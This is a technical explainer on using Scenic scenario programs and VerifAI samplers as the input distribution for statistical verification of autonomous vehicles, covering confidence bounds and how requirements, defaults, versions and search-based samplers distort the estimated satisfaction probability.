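# Scenario programs as the input distribution for statistical checks of autonomous systems

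## What is a scenario program, and what probability is estimated over it?

A scenario program is code that defines a probability distribution over the surroundings of an autonomous system, such as the roads, the weather, the other vehicles and what their drivers do. To check a self-driving car or a drone in simulation, engineers draw many situations from the program, run the system in each one and count how often it behaves as specified. They use the count to derive a statement such as "the specification holds with probability at least 0.99". Scenic, from the University of California, Berkeley, is a language for writing these programs. VerifAI, a toolkit from the same group, draws tests from them and runs the tests in a simulator.

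*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a verification tool that builds on Scenic, using the example of a car with an emergency braking system. The car estimates the distance to the car ahead with a camera and a neural network, and it brakes late if the estimate is too high. The paper splits the car into components with declared inputs and outputs. A perception system uses the camera and neural network to output a distance, a control system turns the distance into a throttle signal, and an actuator accelerates or brakes. Each component has a contract, which pairs an assumption about the component's inputs or surroundings with a guarantee about what the component does when the assumption holds. For the perception system, the assumption might be that a car is driving less than 80 meters ahead, and the guarantee that the estimate is never off by more than 2 meters.

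Proving that guarantee would require a mathematical description of every image that a car ahead can produce. Nobody has one, so engineers test the system instead. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) observed in *Scenic*, the paper that introduced the language, that road tests are slow and expensive, that someone has to label the recordings, and that the rare events that matter most, such as accidents, rarely occur in them. A simulator provides the true distance at every moment, so a short monitoring program can compare it with the camera's estimate and decide whether the guarantee held. According to *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), the tester has to supply a runnable model of the system, a probabilistic model of its environment and a property to check, but the simulator can be a black box.

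### From a described situation to one test

A test begins as a functional scenario, which is a sentence such as "the car turns right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street". Engineers turn it into a logical scenario by adding parameters with ranges. These parameters can cover road width, vehicle positions and speeds, time of day and weather, according to the survey *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023). A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed these three names, which much of the field now uses.

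*SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical tool for modeling scenarios, gives numbers for the bicycle example. The lane is 2.5 to 3.5 meters wide, the car moves at 1.0 to 2.0 meters per second, and the bicycle moves at 0.8 to 1.2 meters per second. One concrete scenario has a lane 3.0 meters wide, a car moving at 1.3 meters per second, and a bicycle moving at 1.0. In steps of 0.1, these ranges contain 605 combinations.

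Ranges alone do not define a probability, because they don't specify whether a lane of 2.5 meters is as common as one of 3.5, or whether fast cars tend to meet slow bicycles. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) describes sampling concrete scenarios as one reason logical scenarios were attractive, but sampling requires deciding how likely each value is. A scenario program specifies these likelihoods. In Scenic, for example, a pair of numbers in parentheses stands for a range in which every value is equally likely.

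One draw from the program gives a scene, a concrete starting configuration of roads, objects, agents and weather. The simulator places the ego vehicle, which carries the system under test, into the scene and starts the simulation. At each time step, the system reads its inputs and computes an output, and the simulator updates the world. The other agents react to the ego vehicle, partly at random, so the same scene can unfold in different ways. The run stops when it reaches an end condition, and the recorded sequence of states is called a trace.

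### The satisfaction probability

Write D for the environment distribution, the distribution over scenes and agent behavior from which the tests are meant to come. The satisfaction probability is then

p(D) = P(a trace meets the contract), with scenes and agent behavior drawn from D.

Vin and colleagues write p(D) as the sum of the probabilities of all traces that meet the contract. The probability of a trace is the probability of its opening scene multiplied by the probability of each random step that follows. A trace meets the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails.

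A camera has a satisfaction probability only with respect to a distribution D, so saying that it "is 99% reliable" without specifying D is incomplete. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by running one driving policy, the neural "expert" that comes with the simulator MetaDrive, on seven routes assembled from straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts. One of their specifications forbids the car to stay below a slow-speed threshold for more than three consecutive steps. Over 1,000 traces per route, the share that met this specification was 0.382 on a route of five pieces (curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve) and 0.980 on a straight road followed by a random choice of curve, intersection or roundabout. Sampling error accounts for at most a few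 percentage points of the difference.

In the same experiment, the policy scored 0.675 on a straight road followed by an intersection, which is hard to reconcile with its 0.980 on the mixed route. If the random choice picks the intersection one time in three, the mixed route cannot score above about 0.89, even with a perfect record on curves and roundabouts. The two intersection scenarios probably differed in the map, the starting speeds or some other detail. Two programs can share a plain-language description and still define different distributions, so a score applies only to the program used to estimate it.

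Weather has a similar effect on perception. Fremont and colleagues trained a car detector on 4,000 images from general road scenarios and tested it on three sets of newly generated images. Its precision, the share of reported cars that were actually there, was 83.1% under the general scenarios, 85.7% at noon in sunshine and 72.8% at midnight in rain. Recall, the share of real cars that it found, stayed between 92.6% and 94.3%. Neither measure is strictly a satisfaction probability, but giving a single precision figure for this detector would require an assumption about how often it rains at night.

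### Estimating the probability from traces

Adding up the probabilities of all possible traces is infeasible, so testers estimate p(D) from a sample of traces, a method called statistical model checking. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes each simulation as a trial whose outcome is 1 if the trace meets the specification and 0 if it does not. If the traces are drawn independently from D, each outcome is 1 with probability p(D), so the fraction of ones estimates p(D).

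A scenario program must give every open choice a probability distribution before the counting starts. Legay and Delahaye warn that the method fails for models that mix random choices with open ones. Suppose a program allows the car ahead either to brake or to keep going but assigns no probabilities to the two. The simulator must still do something in each run, so the final count will depend on whatever rule it uses to choose.

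How many traces are enough? An inequality that Okamoto proved for this case in 1959, and that most people know in Hoeffding's more general form, gives a simple answer. Let n be the number of traces, ε the error that the tester will tolerate, and δ the accepted risk of a larger error, so that the confidence level is 1 − δ. Then the observed fraction lies within ε of p(D) with at least that confidence as long as

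n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, δ is 0.001, the natural logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.60, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 38,005 runs. At thirty seconds per run, that takes about 13 days on one machine. Reducing the error increases the number of runs much faster than raising the confidence does. Halving the error quadruples the runs to about 152,000, while lowering the confidence to 95% at the original error still requires 18,445.

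The formula does not depend on the size of the neural network, the number of parameters in the scene or the shape of D, so the method suits black-box systems. For the same reason, the calculation cannot be used to detect a badly chosen D.

Hoeffding's bound is safe but requires more runs than necessary. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) compared it with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is derived from the exact binomial distribution. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson interval needs 9,701 runs in the worst case, while Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445. The interval also becomes much tighter when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval for estimating probabilities and advise against Hoeffding's bound.

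Safety checks usually need only the lower end of the interval, because it doesn't matter if a component is better than claimed. ScenicProver therefore computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. If k of n traces meet the contract, the lower bound is the value of p at which k or more successes in n runs would have probability exactly δ. When every trace passes, this condition becomes pⁿ = δ, so the bound is the n-th root of δ. For a thousand runs without a failure at 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001), the bound is 0.001 to the power 1/1000, or about 0.993. A component whose true satisfaction probability is 0.993 would pass all thousand runs only about once in a thousand attempts.

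One failure among the thousand runs lowers the bound from 0.993 to about 0.991. Raising the bound to 0.999 at the same confidence takes about 6,900 runs without a failure. For a thousand runs without a failure, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of only 0.941.

Some tools get this step wrong. After a thousand runs without a failure, the textbook interval based on the normal distribution shrinks to the single point 1, which would mean that failure is impossible. Budde and colleagues surveyed the tools for statistical model checking and found many that use approximations of this kind. They also tested such an interval on a small model with a rare but very large outcome. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true average about 39% of the time.

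If a tester recomputes the interval after each run and stops once it looks narrow enough, the interval loses its stated confidence, because when the tester stops depends on the results. ScenicProver avoids this by fixing the number of tests beforehand. If the question is only whether p(D) lies above or below a threshold, a tester can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald designed for stopping as the evidence comes in. This test requires a band around the threshold within which either answer is acceptable.

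### Probability, confidence and the choice of D

A typical result is that "the contract holds with probability at least 0.993, at 99.9% confidence". The 0.993 describes how the component behaves in its environment, and means that up to seven in a thousand traces drawn from D may break the contract.

The 99.9% confidence level describes how reliably the procedure gives a correct bound. If many teams each ran their own thousand tests on the same component and computed the bound the same way, at least 99.9% of them would report a value no higher than the true p(D). Vin and colleagues define soundness this way. A higher confidence level does not make the component safer. With the same thousand clean runs, lowering the confidence level to 95% raises the reported bound from 0.993 to 0.997.

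Neither number measures whether D resembles the roads on which the car will drive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera meets its contract in 99.9% of dry traces and 90% of rainy ones. If the scenario program makes 10% of scenes rainy, p(D) is about 0.989. In a city where 40% of driving takes place in rain, the same camera would reach 0.959. The 38,005 runs from the first program will give an estimate close to 0.989, and a million runs will give a more precise one. More runs will not move the estimate toward 0.959, because the procedure correctly estimates p(D), and only 10% of the scenes in D are rainy.

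The distribution D is easy to overlook when writing a requirement. Vin and colleagues imagine one for their braking system in which the vehicle must never get closer than x meters to the car in front, in at least y% of cases, with z confidence. This doesn't specify the distribution of cases, so a manufacturer could meet the same x, y and z with an easy scenario program or fail them with a hard one.

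The simulator adds a similar gap. Vin and colleagues state in a footnote that their guarantee is sound for the simulated system, and they leave extending it to the real system for future work. In their braking study, the "camera" returns the true distance plus a small random error and uses no images, so the resulting bound depends on that error model as much as on the traffic.

### Where scenario programs came from

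The Berkeley group argued for explicit environment models before it had a language for writing them. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017; first version 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry write that any verification needs a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property to check. For device drivers, engineers can often use an environment model that allows every behavior not expressly ruled out. In rush-hour traffic, they argue, that approach would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice. If the model lets any driver swerve at any moment, verification can find a crash for any car. A probabilistic model can include such swerves and make them rare, but someone then has to specify how probable they are.

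Scenic first appeared in a Berkeley technical report in April 2018 and then at a programming-languages conference in June 2019, according to the later journal version (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The 2019 paper described a scenario program as a specification of the environments in which a system should work with high probability, but its experiments had other aims. Besides the weather tests, Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to debug the car detector. They started from one image in which the detector mistook one car for three, and varied the car's color, position and background to find the cause of the error. They also used Scenic to generate training data. Replacing 5% of a training set with images of partly hidden cars raised precision on such images from 62.8% to 68.9%, with no loss on ordinary ones.

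VerifAI followed in 2019 and used Scenic as its modeling language. Dreossi and colleagues list six uses for it, including falsification (the search for inputs on which the system violates its specification), random variation of a scenario and parameter tuning, but not probability estimation. In one demonstration, falsification revealed that a neural network failed to detect traffic cones when the car behind them was orange, which led to a late lane change and a crash. Such a finding is useful even if orange cars are rare.

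Later work, such as ScenicProver and the 2026 study of composed routes, uses scenario programs mainly to estimate probabilities. This requires more realistic frequencies than the earlier uses did. Fremont and colleagues chose the 5% share of partly hidden cars because the detector performed poorly on them, and for training, that share did not need to match how often cars hide one another on real roads. A satisfaction probability computed over the same mixture would give partly hidden cars a 5% weight, whether or not they are that common in real traffic.

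## What distribution does the text of a Scenic program define?

The program below puts the ego vehicle behind another car that will soon brake. It uses the syntax of Scenic 3, the current major version.

```
 1  param map = localPath('town.xodr')
 2  model scenic.domains.driving.model
 3
 4  sky = Discrete({'SUNNY': 3, 'RAIN': 1})
 5  param weather = sky
 6  v = Range(5, 25)
 7  gap = Range(5, 50)
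 8
 9  behavior DriveThenBrake(target):
10      delay = Range(2, 6)
11      do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=target) for delay seconds
12      while True:
13          strength = TruncatedNormal(0.8, 0.02, 0.5, 1)
14          take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(strength)
15
16  ego = new Car with speed v
17  lead = new Car ahead of ego by gap,
18      with speed v,
19      with behavior DriveThenBrake(v)
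20
21  require gap >= 2 * v
22  require[0.5] sky == 'RAIN'
23  terminate after 15 seconds
```

Line 1 names a map file, and line 2 loads a driving library that defines roads, lanes, cars and common maneuvers. Line 4 picks the weather from a weighted list, so three draws in four are sunny, and line 5 passes the weather to the simulator. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, global parameters like this one have no meaning inside Scenic, so a rainy draw produces rain only if the simulator has a weather type with the name used in the program. Lines 6 and 7 draw a speed in meters per second and a gap in meters, with every value in the range equally likely. Scenic also has `Uniform` for an unweighted list and `Normal` for a bell curve, and users can define their own distributions.

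Every use of `v` refers to the same draw, so both cars start at the same speed. Fremont and colleagues illustrate this rule with the pair (x, x), where x is a random number between 0 and 1; the pair always lies on the diagonal of the unit square. Using `resample(v)` for the second car would give it a separately drawn speed.

Line 16 creates the ego vehicle without a position, so the library places it by default at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there. The ego vehicle has no behavior because the system under test drives it. Line 17 puts the other car `gap` meters ahead, measured from bumper to bumper, and line 19 gives it the behavior defined in lines 9 to 14. That car follows its lane for two to six seconds and then brakes for the rest of the run.

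Scenic draws the values inside a behavior while the simulation is running. The delay on line 10 gets one value per run, but the braking strength on line 13 gets a new value at every time step. At ten steps per second, three seconds of braking use thirty draws, and their average has a standard deviation of about 0.004, compared with 0.02 for a single draw. Moving line 13 above the loop would make some cars brake a little harder than others for the whole run. With a wider spread, that change would determine whether the tests include drivers who brake weakly throughout.

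Line 23 ends the run after 15 seconds, and this limit also affects the result. With a limit of five seconds, a quarter of the runs would end before the car ahead brakes. A scenario can also end on a condition, as in an example from Fremont and colleagues that stops once the ego vehicle is 50 meters from its starting point. If the program above used that condition, a car that kept its speed would cover the 50 meters in ten seconds at 5 m/s and in two seconds at 25 m/s, so runs with the fastest cars would end before the car ahead brakes.

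### How a requirement changes the draws

Line 21 is a hard requirement, which every scene must satisfy. Scenic's *Scene Generation* defines its effect in two steps. Running the program without its requirements gives a first distribution over scenes, here called D₀. The executions that violate a requirement then drop out, and the probabilities of the others are scaled up so that they sum to one. If R is the set of scenes that satisfy every hard requirement, the program defines

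D(s) = D₀(s) / D₀(R) for a scene s in R, and D(s) = 0 otherwise.

Scenic draws scenes from D by rejection sampling. It generates a scene, checks it against the program's requirements, and tries again if the scene fails. The samples follow D exactly, however complicated the requirements are, except for any parameters that an external tool such as VerifAI picks by search. Scenic also rules out in advance some positions that could never pass, such as points too close to the edge of the road for a car to fit. This pruning leaves D unchanged, and Fremont and colleagues report that it can cut the number of samples needed by a factor of three or more.

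The requirement on line 21 keeps only draws whose gap is at least two seconds of travel. If we ignore the weather for now and assume a long straight road, the draws before this requirement is applied spread evenly over a rectangle, with speed from 5 to 25 m/s on the horizontal axis and gap from 5 to 50 m on the vertical axis. Its area is 20 × 45 = 900. At speed v, the requirement keeps only the gaps between 2v and 50, a strip with height 50 − 2v. The height shrinks from 40 at 5 m/s to zero at 25 m/s, so the remaining draws fill a triangle with an area of ½ × 20 × 40 = 400, which is 400/900, or about 44%, of the rectangle.

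The probability density of the speed among the survivors is the height of the strip divided by the area of the triangle:

f(v) = (50 − 2v) / 400 = (25 − v) / 200, for v from 5 to 25.

This density falls linearly from its peak at 5 to zero at 25, so its mean is 5 + 20/3 ≈ 11.7 m/s, although line 6 is still `Range(5, 25)`, which has a mean of 15 m/s. Speeds above 20 m/s make up a quarter of the original draws but only a sixteenth of the accepted scenes. The mean gap rises from 27.5 to 36.7 meters. Speed and gap were independent in the original draws but have a correlation of 0.5 in the accepted scenes.

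Deleting line 21 and writing `gap = Range(2 * v, 50)` on line 7 would give the same set of possible scenes, but Scenic would then accept every draw and the speed would stay uniform. The original program rejects scenes in which a fast driver is too close, whereas the revised one keeps the driver's speed and draws a long enough gap. If the braking system failed in 4% of scenes above 20 m/s and never at lower speeds (invented figures), the original program would give a failure probability of 0.25% and the revised one 1%.

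A requirement also checks only the condition as written, which may differ from what the author intended. Scenic's `mutate` statement adds Gaussian noise to an object's position and heading, with default standard deviations of one meter and five degrees. If the author added `mutate lead`, the noise would move the car but leave the variable `gap` unchanged, so some scenes with less than two seconds of space would still pass the check on line 21.

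### Soft requirements

Line 22 looks like a request for rain in half of the scenes, but 62.5% of the scenes will have rain. Before drawing a scene, Scenic decides at random whether to enforce the soft requirement. With the probability in the brackets, p, it treats the requirement as hard for this scene, and otherwise it ignores it. Let q be the share of scenes that would meet the condition without the soft requirement. The share that meets it with the soft requirement is

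p + (1 − p)q,

which here is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Scenic's reference accordingly promises only that the condition holds with at least the stated probability.

To get a share t of rainy scenes, the author needs p = (t − q)/(1 − q), which is one third if half of the scenes should have rain. Changing the weather weights on line 4 would be simpler. For a condition such as "the other car is visible", the program doesn't contain q, so the author has to estimate it by sampling. A soft requirement produces a mixture in which a fraction p of the scenes come from D restricted to the condition and the rest come from D itself. This can also shift features outside the condition. If visible cars tend to be close, a soft requirement for visibility will also bring the cars closer together.

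According to the Scenic documentation, Scenic decides at random whether to enforce a soft requirement before it samples a scene, and keeps that decision until a scene is accepted. If it decided again after each rejection, the probability of drawing and accepting a rainy scene would be 0.25, and that of drawing and accepting a sunny one would be 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Rain would then make up 0.25/0.625, or 40%, of the accepted scenes, less than the promised half. The formal description by Fremont and colleagues could be read either way. They treat a soft requirement as a hard one that applies with probability p, and they discard every run that violates a requirement. Their claim that the condition holds with probability at least p is true in general only if the decision is kept after a rejection.

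### Requirements on the whole run

Some requirements apply to the whole simulation. `require always` means that a condition must hold at every time step, and `require eventually` means that it must hold at some point. Scenic 3 accepts any formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Behaviors can also have preconditions, which Scenic checks when they start, and invariants, which it checks at each step. By default, Scenic discards any run that violates one of these conditions.

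The system under test can influence which runs survive this check. Fremont and colleagues give `require eventually ego in intersection` as an example. Suppose a faulty system breaks the contract in 10% of runs by stopping in the middle of the road before it reaches the intersection, and meets the contract in all other runs. The satisfaction probability should be 90%, but Scenic discards every run that stops short, so the tester would see only successes.

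Invariants can have the same effect. In another example from the same paper, a lane-following behavior has the invariant that the agent is on the road. If the ego vehicle rams the agent off the road, Scenic may discard the run, including the collision, unless the behavior handles the violation. It is safer to use `require` only for conditions on the surroundings and to put demands on the system in the specification, where a violation counts as a failure.

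### Probabilities that the author did not set

The default position on line 16 is uniform over the area of the road, regardless of traffic. Suppose a town has ten kilometers of quiet streets with 200 vehicles per hour and one kilometer of main road with 2,000 vehicles per hour, all equally wide. The program places the ego vehicle on the main road in one scene out of eleven, but half of the kilometers driven in the town are on that road. A contract that is hard to meet in dense traffic would therefore score better on the program's scenes than in typical driving in the town.

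Line 17 has another hidden effect, because `ahead of` means straight ahead. On a bend with a radius of 200 meters, a point 50 meters straight ahead is about 6 meters off the curve, while a point 10 meters ahead is only 25 centimeters off. Cars must be on the road, so Scenic rejects many of the long gaps on bends but few of the short ones, which leaves straight roads overrepresented among the accepted scenes. The accepted scenes on bends are also slower, because line 21 allows high speeds only with long gaps. The specifier `following roadDirection for gap` would place the car along the road instead, but it measures the distance between the centers of the cars.

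Separate random draws are independent unless a requirement links them. Lines 4 and 6 therefore make high speeds as common in rain as in sunshine, although many drivers slow down when it rains. Linking speed to weather is a little awkward in Scenic because, outside behaviors, an `if` statement cannot depend on a random value. Fremont and colleagues chose this restriction to make sampling more efficient. An author who wants slower traffic in rain can draw weather and speed together from one weighted list of pairs, or write a separate scenario for each kind of weather.

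Defaults are also priors, even those the program's author never looked at. In the library that Fremont and colleagues wrote for the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a car's color follows statistics on real cars, but its model is drawn uniformly from 13, so each makes up about 8% of the traffic, however common it is on real roads. Other defaults put all the probability on one value. For example, an object's initial speed is 0 unless the program or library sets it, so if line 16 left out the speed, the ego vehicle would start every run at rest. Importing another Scenic file also imports its requirements, which can reject scenes even though they don't appear in the main program.

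### Combining scenarios

Scenic lets authors write small scenarios and combine them. `do A, B` runs two scenarios at the same time, and `do A` followed by `do B` on the next line runs them one after the other. `do choose` picks one scenario from a list, and `do shuffle` runs all of them in random order. Fremont and colleagues use this example:

```
do choose RedLightRunner, Jaywalker, ParkedCar
```

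If `RedLightRunner`, `Jaywalker` and `ParkedCar` can all run, each has a probability of one third. These probabilities depend on how finely the author divides the list. If someone replaces `Jaywalker` with two versions, one for each side of the street, jaywalking rises from a third of the runs to half, although nobody decided it was more common. Weights avoid this problem because the author can divide the jaywalker's weight between the two versions. With `{RedLightRunner: 2, Jaywalker: 1, ParkedCar: 1}`, the car that runs a red light appears in half of the runs, and jaywalking stays at a quarter after the split.

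Even with weights, the shares depend on the map, because Scenic chooses only among scenarios whose preconditions hold. A car can run a red light only at an intersection. Suppose 20% of the scenes are at an intersection and the other two scenarios can run anywhere. With the unweighted list, the red-light runner appears in a third of that 20%, or about 7% of all runs, and each of the others in about 47%. On a map with more intersections, the same line of code would produce more red-light runners. If none of the listed scenarios can run at some location, Scenic rejects the simulation, so the tests never cover that location.

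Replacing `choose` with `shuffle` makes each trace include all three hazard scenarios instead of one. If the system fails in 1% of encounters with each hazard, independently of the others, it fails in 1% of traces under `choose` and in 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, under `shuffle`. Weights in a `shuffle` affect only the order in which the scenarios run.

### The same program in different versions

The distribution that a Scenic program defines depends on the version of Scenic that runs it. For example, Scenic 2 rejected scenes with a chair tucked under a table, because it treated each object as a box and counted the overlap between the boxes as a collision. In *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) replaced the boxes with exact three-dimensional shapes, so Scenic 3 accepts these scenes.

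In one test, a robot vacuum cleaner had to clean at least a third of a room within five minutes. The rooms had a dining table with chairs around it, a coffee table and a varying number of toys on the floor. With 16 toys, the robot failed in up to 44% of runs. Each setting had only 25 runs, so the true failure rate could be between about a quarter and two thirds. In some scenes, the robot started under the coffee table or a toy lay under the dining table. Scenic 2 would have rejected all of these scenes, so an estimate made with it would have applied only to rooms in which nothing is underneath anything else.

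Scenic 3 also changed what counts as visible. Scenic 2 ignored obstacles, so it could treat a car behind a building as visible, while Scenic 3 checks for obstacles by tracing rays from the viewer to the object. A requirement that uses `can see` may therefore accept different scenes in the two versions.

Traffic programs are affected as well. The Scenic release notes list several changes that alter the distribution of an older program:

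- Scenic 2 required every object to be visible from the ego vehicle, by default within 50 meters. Scenic 3 dropped this requirement, although a library can restore it. Without it, a second car with no stated position can be anywhere on the map. In a large town, most scenes would then contain no encounter between the two cars, and the satisfaction probability would rise although the system had not changed.
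- In Scenic 2, `ahead of` and similar specifiers ignored the size of the reference object, contrary to the documentation. Line 17 would have measured the gap from the center of the ego vehicle, so with a car 4.5 meters long, the real gap would have been 2.25 meters shorter than the number in the program.
- After a discarded simulation, Scenic 2 tried again from the same scene, up to 100 times by default. Scenic 3 by default makes one attempt and leaves the user to generate a new scene.

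The last change can have a large effect. Suppose two scenes are equally likely, but simulations of the first always pass the requirements and simulations of the second pass one time in ten. With up to 100 attempts per scene, the second scene almost always produces a valid run, so about half of the traces come from each scene. With a new scene after every rejection, only one trace in eleven comes from the second scene. The Scenic 3 default matches the rule that discards whole executions and rescales the rest.

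In the 2019 Scenic paper by Fremont and colleagues, `(5, 25)` meant a uniform draw between 5 and 25. Since Scenic 2, `(5, 25)` has been an ordinary pair of numbers, and the draw is written `Range(5, 25)`.

### Checks before the first simulation

An author can find most of these effects without running a simulator. Scenic's Python interface has a function, `generateBatch`, that returns a list of accepted scenes. A histogram of one feature over these scenes shows its marginal distribution, which is its distribution when all other features are ignored. For the program above, 1,000 scenes give the mean speed with a standard error of about 0.15 m/s, which is easily small enough to distinguish 11.7 from 15. A second histogram from the program without its requirements shows how much of the change comes from rejection. Marginals don't show correlations, so the author should also plot pairs of features,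 such as speed against gap and weather against speed. A map of the ego vehicle's positions would show whether bends are missing.

`generateBatch` and the single-scene function `generate` also return the number of draws. On a straight road, satisfying line 21 alone takes an average of 2.25 draws per scene. When Scenic also enforces the rain requirement, the average is four times as high, or nine, so the program as a whole should average about 5.6. A much higher count would mean that something else is rejecting scenes, such as a default requirement or one from an imported file.

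By default, `generate` stops with an error after 2,000 failed draws, and a script that skips these errors changes the distribution. Suppose a soft requirement with p = 0.5 has a condition that only one scene in 2,000 meets. When Scenic enforces the requirement, about 37% of calls to `generate` reach the limit. If the script skips those calls, the condition holds in about 39% of the remaining scenes instead of at least half.

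For requirements on whole runs, the author also has to count the discarded simulations separately for each version of the system under test. If a new version of the braking software changes the share of discarded runs, the two versions have been tested on different distributions, and their scores are not directly comparable. The `record` statement saves chosen values from each simulation, such as the distance between the cars at every step, so the author can compare them with the intended values.

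The author needs to keep the settings along with the program, because they can change the distribution. The command-line option `--param weather SNOW` replaces the random weather on line 5 with snow in every scene. Line 22 would still reject draws because of `sky`, even though `sky` would no longer affect the weather. The function `conditionOn`, which fixes chosen objects or parameters in all later scenes, also changes the distribution, and the documentation warns users to use it carefully. Scenic can store sampled scenes in a compact form, but later major versions may not be able to read them, so a stored test set should include the Scenic version number.

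## Do the tests that are run follow that distribution?

The bounds on a satisfaction probability assume that the tests are independent draws from the environment distribution D. Scenic's own sampler produces such draws. VerifAI can also choose tests in other ways, but most of these are designed to find failures quickly, so the tests they produce do not follow D.

VerifAI runs tests in a loop. The tester first writes a list of ranges and options in Python, or a Scenic program, to define a feature space, which contains every value that a test can take. A sampler picks a point in this space, the simulator runs the test and returns the trace, and a monitor turns the trace into a score. If the specification requires 5 meters between the centers of two cars, the score can be the smallest distance in the trace minus 5, so a negative score means a violation. VerifAI can store violations in an error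 table for later analysis. Active samplers use the score to choose the next point, while passive samplers ignore it. Estimating the probability of a violation requires only the sign of the score, but a search can also use its size, because a near miss suggests that there may be a collision nearby in the feature space.

### Which samplers draw from D

The *Search Techniques* page of the VerifAI toolkit's documentation lists a sampler for Scenic programs, three active samplers (cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimization) and two passive ones (random and Halton). In 2019, Dreossi and colleagues had classed simulated annealing as passive. The *Multi-Objective Falsification* page adds an active sampler called the multi-armed bandit.

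| Sampler | How it picks the next test | Independent draws from D? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic's own | Runs the program and rejects scenes that violate a requirement | Yes |
| Random | Draws each feature uniformly from its range | Independent, but from D only if D is uniform |
| Halton | Takes the next point of a fixed, evenly spread sequence | No |
| Cross-entropy | Shifts probability toward parts of each range that gave low scores | No |
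| Simulated annealing | Moves on from the current point and accepts worse points less and less often | No |
| Bayesian optimization | Fits a model of the score and picks a point where the model predicts a low or uncertain score | No |
| Multi-armed bandit | Favors parts of each range with many failures and parts it has rarely tried | No |

The random sampler's output is the easiest to mistake for draws from D. If a tester copied only the ranges from the previous section's braking program into a Python feature space, the weights and requirements that shaped D would be lost. The random sampler would then make half of the scenes rainy and include fast cars with short gaps.

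The bandit sampler shows how strongly an active sampler ties each test to earlier ones. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, divide the range of each feature into buckets. After t tests, a bucket that the sampler has tried T times, with a share m of failures, gets the value

m + √(2 ln t / T),

and the next test comes from the bucket with the highest value. Suppose that after 100 tests, one bucket has had 50 tests with 40% failures and another has had 10 tests with none. Their values are 0.83 and 0.96, so the sampler turns to the second bucket. A few more clean tests there would send it back to the first.

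### Parameters that Scenic leaves to another sampler

A Scenic program can take some of its values from VerifAI. Replacing `Range(5, 50)` with `VerifaiRange(5, 50)` in the braking program would make the gap an external parameter. According to Scenic's source code, the external sampler supplies the values of all external parameters before Scenic draws the rest as usual. VerifAI uses Halton points unless the program names another sampler, so this change replaces independent draws of the gap with a fixed sequence.

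A search over one external parameter can also shift features that Scenic still draws at random. Suppose the cross-entropy sampler divides the gap into five buckets and comes to choose mostly the shortest, from 5 to 14 meters. The program requires a gap of at least two seconds of travel, so Scenic rejects any speed above 7 m/s for these gaps. Nearly all tests would then involve slow cars, even though the line of code that draws the speed has not changed.

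The tests may also fail to follow the weights on external parameters. The code passes these weights only to the cross-entropy sampler, which starts from them and then moves away. With the default sampler, the weights in `VerifaiOptions({'SUNNY': 3, 'RAIN': 1})` would have no effect, and rain should come up in about half of the draws instead of a quarter.

### The share of failures in a search

Suppose that a scenario drawn from D has a 2% chance of violating the specification. If an active sampler finds the violating region and runs half of its tests there, half of its tests fail, although the satisfaction probability under D is still 98%. Applying the Clopper-Pearson formula to 500 failures in 1,000 tests would give a failure probability between 47% and 53% at 95% confidence, and a sampler that found failures more often would give a higher estimate for the same system.

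Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues' group at Berkeley compared the Halton and bandit samplers directly in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues, 2021). They tested the open-source driving software Apollo 6.0 in ten traffic situations, running each sampler for 30 minutes per situation. In one situation, an oncoming car encroaches on the ego vehicle's lane. Apollo came too close to the other car in 30 of 76 runs (39%) with the Halton sampler and in 47 of 53 (89%) with the bandit sampler. When Apollo turned left while a pedestrian crossed, there were 5 violations in 60 runs with the Halton sampler and none in 58 with the bandit sampler. Chance could explain much of the second difference but not the first.

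A search can therefore give a fraction that is too high or too low. Viswanadha and colleagues warn that a search biased toward failures may cover only part of the test space. Any failure it finds is still a real failure of the simulated system, but finding none does not bound the failure probability. If the tester knows how likely the sampler was to choose each test, importance weighting can sometimes recover an estimate of that probability from the results.

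### Why Halton points do not fit the binomial bounds

Halton points are the same every time, so they are not random draws and a 95% confidence level has no meaning for them. They look more like a fair sample because they cover each range evenly. Each feature uses its own base, and each new point falls into a gap left by earlier ones. In base 2, the sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, as in an example from the University of Southern Denmark (SDU).

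The binomial bound can be too high or too low. The first 1,023 points in base 2 are the multiples of 1/1,024 between 0 and 1. If the system passes at all of them and the failures form a single interval, that interval covers less than 0.1% of the range. The binomial bound for 1,023 passed tests at 99.9% confidence is almost 0.7%, which is too cautious. But if the failures lie in many narrow bands between the points, half of the range could fail without any test failing. Such a pattern is contrived, but the binomial bound holds for any pattern when the draws are independent.

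With many features, short Halton sequences also create correlations between features. If eight features use the first eight prime numbers as bases, the seventh and eighth use 17 and 19. Their first sixteen points are (1/17, 1/19), (2/17, 2/19) and so on, which lie close to a diagonal line. If these features were speed and gap, the first sixteen tests would contain no fast car with a short gap.

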